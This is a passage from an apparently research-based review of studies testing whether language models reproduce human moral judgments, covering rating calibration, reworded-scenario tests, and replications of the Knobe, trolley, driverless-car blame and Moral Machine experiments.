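A defender of the high correlations can reasonably reply that ordering the cases correctly reflects real knowledge, and that what a 3 means on a scale from -4 to 4 is a matter of convention. People differ in how freely they use the extremes, and psychologists often adjust for that. Separating good from bad is also harder than it sounds. Two of the 30 statements involve cutting hair: in one, people cut off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the other, they shave their own heads when a partner needs radiation therapy. GPT-4o-mini rated the first -3.90 and the second 3.83. A psychologist looking for a few clearly wrong and clearly admirable acts for a pilot study could safely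 use such ratings.

On this view, the remedy for the exaggeration is to collect human ratings for some items, fit a line that converts the model's scale to the human one, and apply it to the rest. *Omics data in relative values are almost subcompositionally coherent*, a paper about biological measurements, uses a version of Lin's coefficient that rescales one list before comparing it with the other. On the 30 acts, the same adjustment lifts the coefficient from 0.96 to 0.99. A fitted line does even more for the size of the errors. The best one is

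$$\text{predicted human rating} = 0.19 + 0.76 \times \text{model rating}$$

and it cuts the mean absolute error from 0.89 points to 0.33. Most of GPT-4o-mini's error on these items is therefore stretching, which is easy to correct.

But the two-number rater does slightly better. It predicts the average human rating for each group, -2.75 for every bad act and 2.99 for every good one, and has an error of 0.31. Both errors are somewhat too low because each rule was fitted to the same acts it predicts. The comparison still suggests that, after recalibration, the model's finer distinctions added nothing useful overall on this list.

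The reason is that GPT-4o-mini's ratings exaggerate the difference between good and bad acts but nearly erase the differences among bad ones. Across the whole list, a one-point difference between human averages goes with a difference of about 1.3 points between the model's ratings. Among the bad acts alone, it goes with a difference of only 0.2. A single straight line can't correct both faults. The line above shrinks the model's scale by about a quarter, which makes the second fault slightly worse by turning 0.2 into 0.15. The second fault is more damaging for psychologists, because moral psychology experiments often compare two versions of the same bad act.

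A curved conversion could spread out ratings that crowd near the end of the scale, but it could not separate acts that received the same score, such as shaking the baby and executing the soldiers. Averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, may help with such ties, as two acts can share -4 as the most likely answer but differ in how likely that answer is. Wu and Shi used this method. Kirgis used it for models whose probabilities were available and averaged ten separate answers for the others. Averaging repeated answers helps only if they vary, and GPT-4o-mini often gave the same answer each time.

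Kirgis's results suggest that a conversion making all of a model's ratings harsher or milder wouldn't be enough to match them to people's. If a model is too lenient about disloyalty and too severe about cruelty, the conversion will reduce one error and increase the other. Kirgis also included breaches of custom that aren't really moral, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Meta's models and xAI's Grok rated these at least as severely as people did, while other developers' models rated them close to zero. A researcher would need human ratings of every kind of act to work out a separate correction for each kind, and probably for each developer's models.

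Recalibration is more likely to work on models that already make finer distinctions. Strimling and colleagues' 555 everyday situations include many that people rated neither very appropriate nor very inappropriate, and GPT-5's estimates still correlated with the human averages at about 0.95. A model that only sorted situations into acceptable and unacceptable would have more difficulty reaching that correlation with so many cases in the middle.

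When a model chooses between answers instead of rating them, its confidence also has to be calibrated. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to each choice in a dilemma with the share of people who made that choice. It used mean absolute error and cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something many people chose. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement with people's choices, at 0.65. GPT models and the Claude 4.5 series had relatively high agreement but were overconfident. On a measure of how often choices were close to evenly split, people scored 0.6 and these models scored 0.2 or less. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, had an agreement score of only 0.45 but came much closer to people's score on the second measure, at 0.5.

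## Tests with reworded scenarios

Recalibration can correct how a model uses a rating scale, but not its failure to change a rating when the act changes. Schröder and colleagues tested for this failure by taking scenarios on which models and people agreed almost perfectly and changing a few words in each.

### Thirty pairs of sentences

They chose 30 of the 464 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and gave them all the same format, so that each describes something "Person X" did. They then wrote a second version of each scenario that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by changing only one letter. In one original, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the reworded version "to shave him".

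The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each person to rate either the original or the reworded sentences, so nobody could compare the two versions. The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. Following Dillion and colleagues' procedure, the researchers gave four models the same instructions and some rated examples. They repeated each query ten times.

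Two of the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The paper's tables label the latter GPT-4, which is a different, larger model. The third was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The paper describes it only as the foundation of the fourth model, Centaur, so it is unclear whether it was the base or the tuned version. A team led by Marcel Binz had built Centaur by training Llama further on about 10 million answers that people gave in 160 psychology experiments. The team presented it as able to predict human behavior in any experiment that can be described in words.

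| | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, reworded sentences | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average shift between versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

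All four models matched people's ratings on the original sentences, but much less closely on the reworded ones. A correlation of about 0.5 on the reworded sentences doesn't show that a model responded to the changes. Giving each reworded sentence the average human rating of its original would produce a correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of the new sentences, because many of the rewordings left some of the original goodness or badness in place. The two GPT models did no better. Llama and Centaur scored slightly higher, but with only 30 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.64 runs from 0.36 to 0.81, which includes 0.54.

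Individual pairs show the failure more plainly.

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course during a marathon in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
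| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's answer sheet → notes about the final exam | -2.24 → -1.27 | -3.80 → -2.37 |

People's average rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other on eight of the 30 pairs, though only barely in one case, while GPT-4o-mini's never crossed. The rewordings shrank the rating gap between the originally good acts and the originally bad ones from 5.7 points to 1.3 for people, and from 7.5 to 6.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

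GPT-4o-mini's ratings did shift by more than a point on four pairs: the last two in the table, one in which "broke the hand" of a wounded combatant became "took the hand", and one in which a morgue employee removes pizza from a dead body instead of eating it there. They shifted further than people's did on the copied notes and the combatant's hand. Most of these four edits removed the word that made the act wrong, but that can't fully explain the shifts, because removing "shortcut", "shame" and "whip" had almost no effect on the model's ratings of three other acts. Besides responding too weakly, the model responded to the wrong edits. Among the 14 originally bad acts, the size of its shift was unrelated to the size of people's (r = -0.02, calculated from the published averages).

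### The argument from similar wording

Schröder and colleagues had predicted this result from a general argument about machine learning. A trained system can be expected to handle new data that resembles its training data. They argue that for a language model, this means resembling the training data's token sequences, because the model is trained only on tokens. In their view, further training on human preferences doesn't change this, since it also uses text. A reworded sentence with nearly the same tokens should therefore get nearly the same rating, even if its meaning has changed. Since new experiments are usually meant to present something new, they conclude that models can't be relied on to stand in for participants.

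The argument also implies that ratings should become unreliable when the wording changes a lot but the meaning stays the same. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this second prediction, and the evidence is much less favorable to it. Putting the original scenarios into the "Person X" format changed more words in some sentences than the later change from "shame" to "shave", yet correlations with people's ratings stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. Cho and colleagues' garbled sentences are a harder test because their tokens differed greatly from those of the correct versions, and the models' moral ratings still followed the meaning.

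*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It edited accounts of personal conflicts whose narrators ask whether they were in the wrong, and counted how often four models changed their verdicts. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation about an inheritance took place over breakfast, flipped 6.9% of verdicts, while retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%. That difference fits the argument from wording, since the retelling replaces many more words. But replacing "AITA" (short for "am I the asshole", the standard opening on a popular web forum) with "am I at fault" flipped 21.3%. Evidently, changing a few words can have a large effect on a model's verdict if they signal what kind of text it is reading. Some of these flips may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

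*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) also gives direct evidence that small edits can change a model's verdict. It tested 14 models, all much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, on 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. It then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) behind each judgment. The heads it found draw on the words that differ between the two versions, and copying a head's output from one version into the other moves the model's answer. Near-identical token sequences therefore don't have to get near-identical judgments. But this doesn't show that the same models would respond correctly to "rightfully", because "mocking" is negative in almost any sentence, and a model could get that pair right by reacting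 to the word alone.

The argument is therefore too strong if it means that only token overlap matters. A weaker version remains plausible, in which models respond to meaning, but a familiar or emotionally loaded sentence can outweigh a small word that reverses its meaning. If so, a model may do well on most vignettes and still fail on the kind that Schröder and colleagues wrote.

### Weak points in the experiment

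Many of the reworded sentences are absurd. One person blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, another rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and another offers to paint an elderly neighbor's dog. It is unclear what a moral rating of such sentences measures, and psychologists are unlikely to need a model to rate them. A model might also treat a strange word as a mistake and rate the sentence the writer probably meant, although the instructions were written to prevent that.

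However, five of the reworded scenarios are ordinary, so absurdity can't explain their results: running a marathon on its course, campaigning for people who were rightly convicted, shaving an elder, putting debts before the children's food, and a politician spending tax money on an extension to the city instead of their own home. People's average ratings of these scenarios shifted by 2.9 to 4.0 points, while GPT-4o-mini's shifted by at most a quarter of a point.

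People also disagreed more about the reworded sentences. The standard deviation of their ratings averages 2.23 points, compared with 1.58 for the originals. This hardly affects the correlations, because so many people rated each sentence that the noise ceiling is 0.99 even on the reworded list. But some participants may also have misread the sentences. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" got an average rating of 1.76, which is mild approval. Running the marathon course in order to win got 1.22, with a standard deviation of 2.68. If nobody had rated it below zero, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 1.84, so some people must have condemned an ordinary runner, perhaps because they skimmed the sentence and assumed the runner cheated. The comparison is still a fair test of how well models simulate participants, because a simulation should reproduce skimming too.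 It is a less clean test of whether models understand what they read, because the human averages don't come entirely from careful reading.

The prompt could also have contributed. Its rated examples followed Dillion and colleagues' procedure, so they presumably showed ordinary acts with expected ratings. People in the reworded group read many peculiar sentences in a row and could learn to read closely, while the examples may have led the models to give familiar-sounding acts their usual ratings. Ordinary examples might also have encouraged ratings near the ends of the scale, where small changes are hard to detect. A tendency toward extreme ratings wouldn't explain the -3.90 for the marathon runner, though, because that rating is at the wrong end of the scale.

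The study tried only one prompt, and results from a single prompt can be very misleading. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study that had put two trolley dilemmas to OpenAI models. It then varied the prompt, such as by describing the dilemma in full instead of saying "You know the Trolley Problem," and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. Adding two or three reworded sentences to the rated examples would have been an easy check on the moral ratings.

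### Llama and Centaur

The case against Llama and Centaur is weaker than the case against the GPT models. Schröder and colleagues compared how closely each rater's two sets of ratings correlated with each other, since a rater who ignores the changes should have a correlation near 1. For people it was 0.54 and for Llama 0.80. To test a difference between two correlations, they used Fisher's transformation:

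$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.80) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.54)}{\sqrt{2/(30-3)}} = 1.82$$

A gap at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But the researchers made eight such comparisons, and after correction for that the figure is 28% for Llama and 12% for Centaur. By this test, neither model was significantly less sensitive to the rewording than people were. (The formula also assumes that the two correlations come from separate sets of sentences, when both come from the same 30.)

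The researchers then ran a second test on these two models. They fitted a line predicting each reworded sentence's rating from the original's, first for people and the model together and then for each separately. Separate lines fitted clearly better (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for Centaur), so both models responded to the rewordings differently from people. The test can't explain this difference. In particular, it can't show that the models were relying on wording alone, because both models' ratings moved by more than a point on average.

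Training Centaur on 10 million human answers barely changed its ratings, which correlated with Llama's at 1.00 on the original sentences and 0.92 on the reworded ones. This suggests that Centaur may not always behave like a human participant, as it was built to do in any experiment. But Binz and colleagues found that it also predicted people's answers better than Llama did on tasks outside its training set, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Both results can hold because a new task is often just unfamiliar, whereas the reworded sentences were built to resemble something familiar and mean something else.

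Other researchers have mostly repeated the headline finding. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions, which is true of GPT-4o-mini but not of Llama or Centaur. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Centaur result as a finding about the limits of such models. No one seems to have replied directly to the experiment or run the 30 pairs on models from 2026.

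### Altered riddles and newer models

The closest test of recent models uses riddles instead of moral scenarios. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words in each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the story makes sense without a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

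The weakness extends beyond the small models from 2024, but not to every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized most of the altered riddles as altered, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. None of the models used extended step-by-step reasoning, which could make a considerable difference. Schröder and colleagues base their argument partly on theory-of-mind stories, which test whether a reader can keep track of what a character believes. Earlier models ignored small changes to these stories, such as making a container transparent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering got almost all of its modified stories right, but cautions that they might still succeed through superficial patterns because the classic version is so widely known. Current models may well do better on the marathon runner scenario, especially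 if they reason before answering.

### Memorized wording or shallow reading

Two faults could produce these results. A model may have memorized a published sentence along with people's judgment of it, and repeat that judgment for any similar sentence. Or it may infer a sentence's meaning from the most striking words and miss the word that reverses it, even in a sentence nobody has written before.

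There is good evidence that models solve riddles partly from memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to get the altered version wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same pattern in logic puzzles, where eleven models confidently repeated memorized solutions that no longer fit.

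It is less clear that this carries over to the moral scenarios, because verbatim memory is a less likely explanation for them than for riddles. The scenarios are far less famous than the riddle about the cowboy, and text-davinci-003 did not reproduce them word for word when Dillion and colleagues tested it. Some do circulate with their ratings, however. *Do large language models rank moral values?* reprints the stray cats, the confined wife and the copied answer sheet, each with its average human rating, and Clifford and colleagues' vignettes had already been public for years.

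Testing models on new sentences with the same kind of trap would separate the two explanations. For example, a sentence could say that Person X petitioned a chess federation to lift a ban on a player it had wrongly found guilty of cheating, and a second version could change "wrongly" to "rightly". No model could have memorized a judgment of that new sentence. If models handled the new pairs well but still failed on the published ones, the likely cause would be memorized wording. If they failed on both, that would suggest shallow reading. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) runs a similar test with puzzles, moving 64 of its altered puzzles, all with simple answers, to new settings while keeping their structure and answers. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) shows how to do part of this for moral scenarios. It takes its 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection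 and removes morally loaded words that might give the answer away.

The experiment would also need a plain description of each altered act, without wording meant to mislead the model. If a model condemned a runner who "followed the marked route and tried to finish first", the error would lie in its estimate of what people think of runners, rather than in memory or careless reading. Asking the model to restate each sentence before rating it would show whether it had registered the changed word.

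Psychologists using models could mostly avoid this problem by writing new vignettes if it comes from memorized wording. But if models read shallowly, the problem would affect any experiment that compares two versions of a story differing in one phrase.

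## Moral psychology experiments repeated with models as participants

Psychologists often compare two versions of a story to find out what a judgment depends on. They change one thing, such as who acts or how they do it, and randomly assign each participant to one version. The result that matters is how much the answers differ between versions, not whether each answer matches the human norm.

In a famous 2003 experiment of this kind, the philosopher Joshua Knobe had people read one of two stories about the chairman of a company's board. In one, the chairman approves a program that will raise profits and harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all about the harm. In the other, the program will help the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had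 helped intentionally. The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, so whether a side effect is bad seems to influence people's judgment of whether it was intentional, even though that judgment looks purely factual.

To repeat the experiment with a model, researchers give it one version in a fresh conversation, record the answer and start again, often hundreds of times. Each conversation counts as one simulated participant. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for running such experiments. Some researchers want to know whether models can stand in for people, so they count a mismatch with human answers as a failure. Others want to learn about the models themselves, so they treat a mismatch as evidence about how models behave.

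Many of these studies report the size of an effect as Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average answers to the two versions, and s is the typical standard deviation of the answers within a version. For people, s mostly measures how much individuals disagree, while for a model it measures how much the answer varies across repeats of the same question. A model can therefore have a much larger d than people do even if the difference between its average answers is no larger.

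### One model, a thousand runs

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 experiments on text-davinci-003, the model whose ratings had correlated at 0.95 with human averages. The experiments came from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated 28 published psychology studies with new participants. The other 14 studies used pictures, handwriting or something else that didn't suit a text-only model.

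The researchers ran each of the 14 experiments about 1,000 times but could analyze only eight of them. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight (37.5%) and the Many Labs 2 result in three, though not the same three. Many Labs 2, which used human participants, had reproduced four of the eight original findings, only one more than the model.

In the other six experiments, the model gave the same answer to a key question in at least 99% of runs, which left too little variation for the planned statistics. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as if they had one right answer. The six included Knobe's chairman experiment, a pair of trolley dilemmas and a survey of moral values. The 37.5% figure is therefore very weak evidence about moral judgment, because it excludes the best-known moral experiments in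 the set.

In the trolley dilemmas, participants judge whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a large man in front of it. The answer was no to pushing the man in all 1,030 runs and yes to diverting the trolley in 36%. People also accept diverting the trolley more often than pushing the man, but the planned test couldn't be run.

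In the chairman's case, whether the model showed Knobe's effect depended on the order of the answer options. Many Labs 2 had asked people how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, on a seven-point scale. When the options ran from none to a lot, the model gave the most blame possible for the harm in every run and the most praise possible for the help in 99% of runs, so it treated the two side effects alike. When the options ran from a lot to none, it gave the most blame in 94% of runs and no praise in 96%, an extreme version of the asymmetry in people's answers.

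The survey of moral values first asks people to place themselves on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The model nearly always chose the last option listed, which was "strongly conservative" in the original order (99.6% of runs) and "strongly liberal" when the order was reversed (99.3%). The survey then asks how relevant concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty are to right and wrong. The model's answers to these questions were steadier. Runs that had chosen "liberal" matched human liberals somewhat better than the "conservative" runs did, but their answers were still closer to those of human conservatives.

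The researchers tested nine uniform answers by reversing the order of the options. Six stayed the same, including the rejection of pushing the man, so option order doesn't explain every uniform answer.

One might hope to restore the missing variety by changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. If z_i is the model's raw score for option i, the probability of choosing that option at temperature T is

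$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Park and colleagues used the default temperature of 1. A model that chooses one of two options 99% of the time at that setting would still choose the same option 91% of the time at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature would also only add randomness, whereas people's disagreements are related to differences in age, religion, politics and many other characteristics.

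Another approach is to give the model a persona. Park and colleagues did this for the dilemma about pushing a man onto the tracks, assigning each run a random combination of traits such as age, race, religion and education. All 982 runs still rejected pushing him. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, had more success in a pilot study that gave several models the Many Labs 2 experiments. Their personas included personality traits as well as demographic ones, and made the variance of the answers 2.4 times larger. The share of experiments that matched the Many Labs 2 outcome rose from 7.7% to 37.5%. But of the findings that had replicated with people, only 55.6% also appeared with personas.

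### Which effects carried over

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with four tuned models: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B. They requested 100 answers from each model per experiment, except in the consent experiment, where they requested 200.

One of the eight was the survey of moral values. GPT-4, Claude and Llama now always answered that they were politically moderate, regardless of the order of the options, and Gemini nearly always did. Almeida and colleagues suspect that developers had since tuned their models toward the middle. If so, the tuning replaced one uniform answer with another. All four models gave loyalty less weight than people did, which fits Kirgis's later finding that models rate disloyalty leniently.

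The table shows the other seven experiments. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's average answers and people's across the versions of each experiment. The side-effects experiment had too few versions to calculate a correlation.

| Experiment | People | Models | GPT-4's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (Knobe) | More often call a harmful side effect intentional than a helpful one | Same in all four, and 100% against 0% in three | – |
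| Deception | Mostly judge lies forbidden, permitted or required as the stories intend | Broadly the same in the two that gave enough usable answers | 0.96 |
| Rule-breaking | Care about a rule's purpose mainly when the purpose is good | Same in all four | 0.92 |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown | Judge the same conduct more harshly if it turned out badly | Same in three, with much larger effects | 0.84 |
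| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | Most of the effects become small | Most disappear in GPT-4 and Gemini, shrink in Claude and grow in Llama | 0.96 |
| Consent | Accept consent from a capable person who didn't think it over | Rate such consent lower than careful consent in all three analyzed | 0.58 |
| Causation | Rate a rule-breaker as more of a cause in some situations and less in others | Two of the four follow both halves of the pattern | 0.68 |

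The causation experiment shows most clearly why a correlation can't replace a test of the effect. In one of its stories, a boss tells Suzy to be in a room at 9 a.m. and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off. Compared with how they would judge Billy if he had been allowed in, people see him as more of a cause if the detector needs two people to set it off, and as less of a cause if one person is enough. The psychologists who designed the experiment think people imagine what would have happened if Billy had obeyed. In the first case the detector would have stayed silent, and in the second Suzy would have set it off anyway.

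GPT-4 and Gemini rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in both situations. Claude's and Llama's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's in both, though the shifts in the second situation were small and uncertain. GPT-4 was the only model whose average ratings correlated significantly with people's across the 16 versions, while Claude's correlation was -0.01. A researcher who used correlation to choose a model to replace human participants would therefore have picked GPT-4, which did not reproduce the central finding.

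In the hindsight experiments, Llama's average answers similarly correlated with people's, at 0.82, even though the experimental change affected its judgments differently. When people see both the good and the bad outcome of the same conduct, they largely stop letting the outcome affect how risky or negligent they think it was. Seeing both made Llama's judgments more sensitive to the outcome on five of the six questions.

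No model's answers about consent correlated significantly with people's. On average, people rated the validity of consent 5.98 out of 7 when the person giving it had thought carefully, and 6.38 when the person was capable of careful thought but hadn't done it. All three models that Almeida and colleagues analyzed rated the second kind of consent lower. The difference between people's two ratings was small and just short of statistical significance in the reanalysis (p = 0.052), so it is safer to say that people ignored the lack of thought than that they preferred it. The models' answers are closer to the usual view in philosophy and law, which holds that valid consent must be autonomous. They may reflect what scholars write about consent more than what ordinary people think, but the experiment didn't test this.

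Missing answers are another problem. Llama never gave a usable answer about deception, and Claude failed to give one in 73% of its attempts. In the first hindsight experiment, only 28 of Gemini's 100 answers were usable. Claude gave no valid answers about consent to sex. When failures cluster around sensitive topics, the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample of how the model would answer.

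The models' answers also varied less than people's in most of the experiments. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always called the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional. GPT-4 put the probability of an accident at 50% in all 99 of its usable runs, for both outcomes. Rule-breaking was the main exception, with an average standard deviation of 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people, so even tuned models do not always give uniform answers.

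### Blame for human and machine drivers

People tend to judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver who causes the same harm. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this bias in three experiments. The first repeated a Chinese study in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian while either the person or the automated system is driving. GPT-4 blamed the automated system more than the person, as human participants had, while GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference.

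Those results might have been in a model's training data, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new scenario and collected human and model answers to it in the same month. In the scenario, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. The vehicle's driver is either a person or a fully automated system. Ratings ran from 1 to 10. This time GPT-3.5 showed the bias too.

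| | Human driver | Machine driver | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame: people | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Blame: GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| Blame: GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Causal responsibility: people | 6.08 | 6.82 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Causal responsibility: GPT-4 | 6.45 | 7.89 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| Causal responsibility: GPT-3.5 | 6.06 | 6.78 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

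The last two columns differ because d depends on how much answers vary as well as how far the average rating moves. On causal responsibility, GPT-3.5's ratings moved almost exactly as far as people's, but its d is twice as large because its answers varied half as much. On blame, its ratings moved less than people's, yet its d is more than double theirs. GPT-4 does exaggerate the difference in blame, since its ratings moved about twice as far as people's, but its d is five times theirs because its answers also varied less. Dividing every difference in blame by the human standard deviation gives a fairer comparison: 0.59 for people, 1.15 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for GPT-3.5.

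The scenario was new, but the models could have learned a general suspicion of driverless cars from news reports and online arguments, as many people probably did.

Another doubt is that the models' harsher blame of the machine in the first and third experiments may have been aimed partly at the manufacturer. The question in those experiments named "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together, so it compared one driver with a machine plus a company. The second experiment used four accidents from an American study and asked about the car alone. There, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, as people had. But people had also rated the car's action as more intentional and the car as more responsible, while the models mostly gave the opposite ratings. Their explanations mentioned that a car has no intentions and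 that its developers share the responsibility. Asking about the car and the company separately would settle which one the models were blaming.

### Dilemmas about sacrifice

The two trolley dilemmas belong to a larger set that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues used to compare "personal" harm, such as pushing someone to their death, with "impersonal" harm, such as diverting a trolley. People are usually less willing to endorse a sacrifice when the harm is personal. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 of Greene's scenarios, including some non-moral ones, to 30 people and to two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

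All three groups endorsed impersonal sacrifices more often than personal ones. The effect size (d) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. The last figure mainly reflects how uniform the answers were. Endorsement rates for the two kinds of dilemma can differ by at most 1, so a d of 12.11 requires a standard deviation below 1/12.11, or about 0.08. A general leaning toward "no" or toward inaction wouldn't fully explain the effect, because it should lower endorsement of both kinds of sacrifice.

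Garcia and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003 endorsed personal sacrifices less often than people did, contrary to the popular idea that machines are coldly utilitarian. They suggest that training newer models to give socially acceptable answers makes those answers less diverse. The comparison between the two models is consistent with this, since text-davinci-003 was tuned further. But because both models were tuned, the comparison can't show whether their answers already differed between personal and impersonal harm after pretraining.

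The Moral Machine experiment varies many details at once. For *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) generated 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The scenarios randomly varied the victims' species, age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve. Takemoto gave all 50,000 to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 chat model, and 10,000 to GPT-4.

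GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to people. As in the large-scale Moral Machine study, GPT-4's main preferences were stronger than people's, including its preference for sparing pedestrians who obeyed the law. Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets and, unlike people, favored passengers over pedestrians. A larger Llama 2 model answered almost none of the questions.

PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often replied, falsely, that its choice would kill fewer people. It may have confused who would die with who would be spared. An apparent difference in values can therefore be a reading error, and in this case the evidence for one came only from asking for reasons.

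If models always gave the most common human answer, that would explain much of the exaggeration in all these experiments. Dillion and colleagues had warned of this tendency. Knobe's 82% and 23% would become 100% and 0%, as they did for three of Almeida and colleagues' models. The 83% of people in Many Labs 2 who rejected pushing the man would become 100%, as they did for text-davinci-003.

The habit doesn't explain all the results. Text-davinci-003 rejected diverting the trolley in 64% of runs, although the effect size in Many Labs 2 implies that about 70% of people accepted it. In another experiment, about traveling to a distant store to save money, the model chose to make the trip in every run, even in the version where 68% of people declined. Some of the uniform answers match those of most people, while others seem to originate with the model.

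### Larger collections of experiments

Estimating how often models reproduce human effects in general takes more than a handful of famous dilemmas. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025). Most of the experiments weren't specifically about morality. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, they included nearly 700 tests of main effects (the effect of changing one thing) and more than 160 tests of interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another.

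The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. The figure for interactions matters more for theories of moral judgment, because these theories often predict interactions. One example is the finding about Billy and the motion detector, where breaking a rule raises or lowers his causal rating depending on how the detector works.

When the original study had found no effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. They reproduced the effects that people did show about as often, so a significant result from a model is very weak evidence that people would show any effect. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, as Cui and colleagues suggest, pointing to the models' less noisy data, but this is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

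The models' effects were also two to three times as large as people's, measured by Fisher's z, the artanh of a correlation. Li, one of the three researchers, told the university that repeated calls go to essentially the same model, so answers within each group vary less than people's do. A psychologist who used a model's effect size to plan a study could recruit far too few people. The uncertainty in z shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect half as large as expected takes about four times as many people, and one a third as large takes about nine times as many.

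Replication rates were lower for experiments on race, gender and ethics. Li said that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms, and attributed this to the developers' safeguards. If so, tuning contributed to the mismatch, but the study could not check this because it included no base models.

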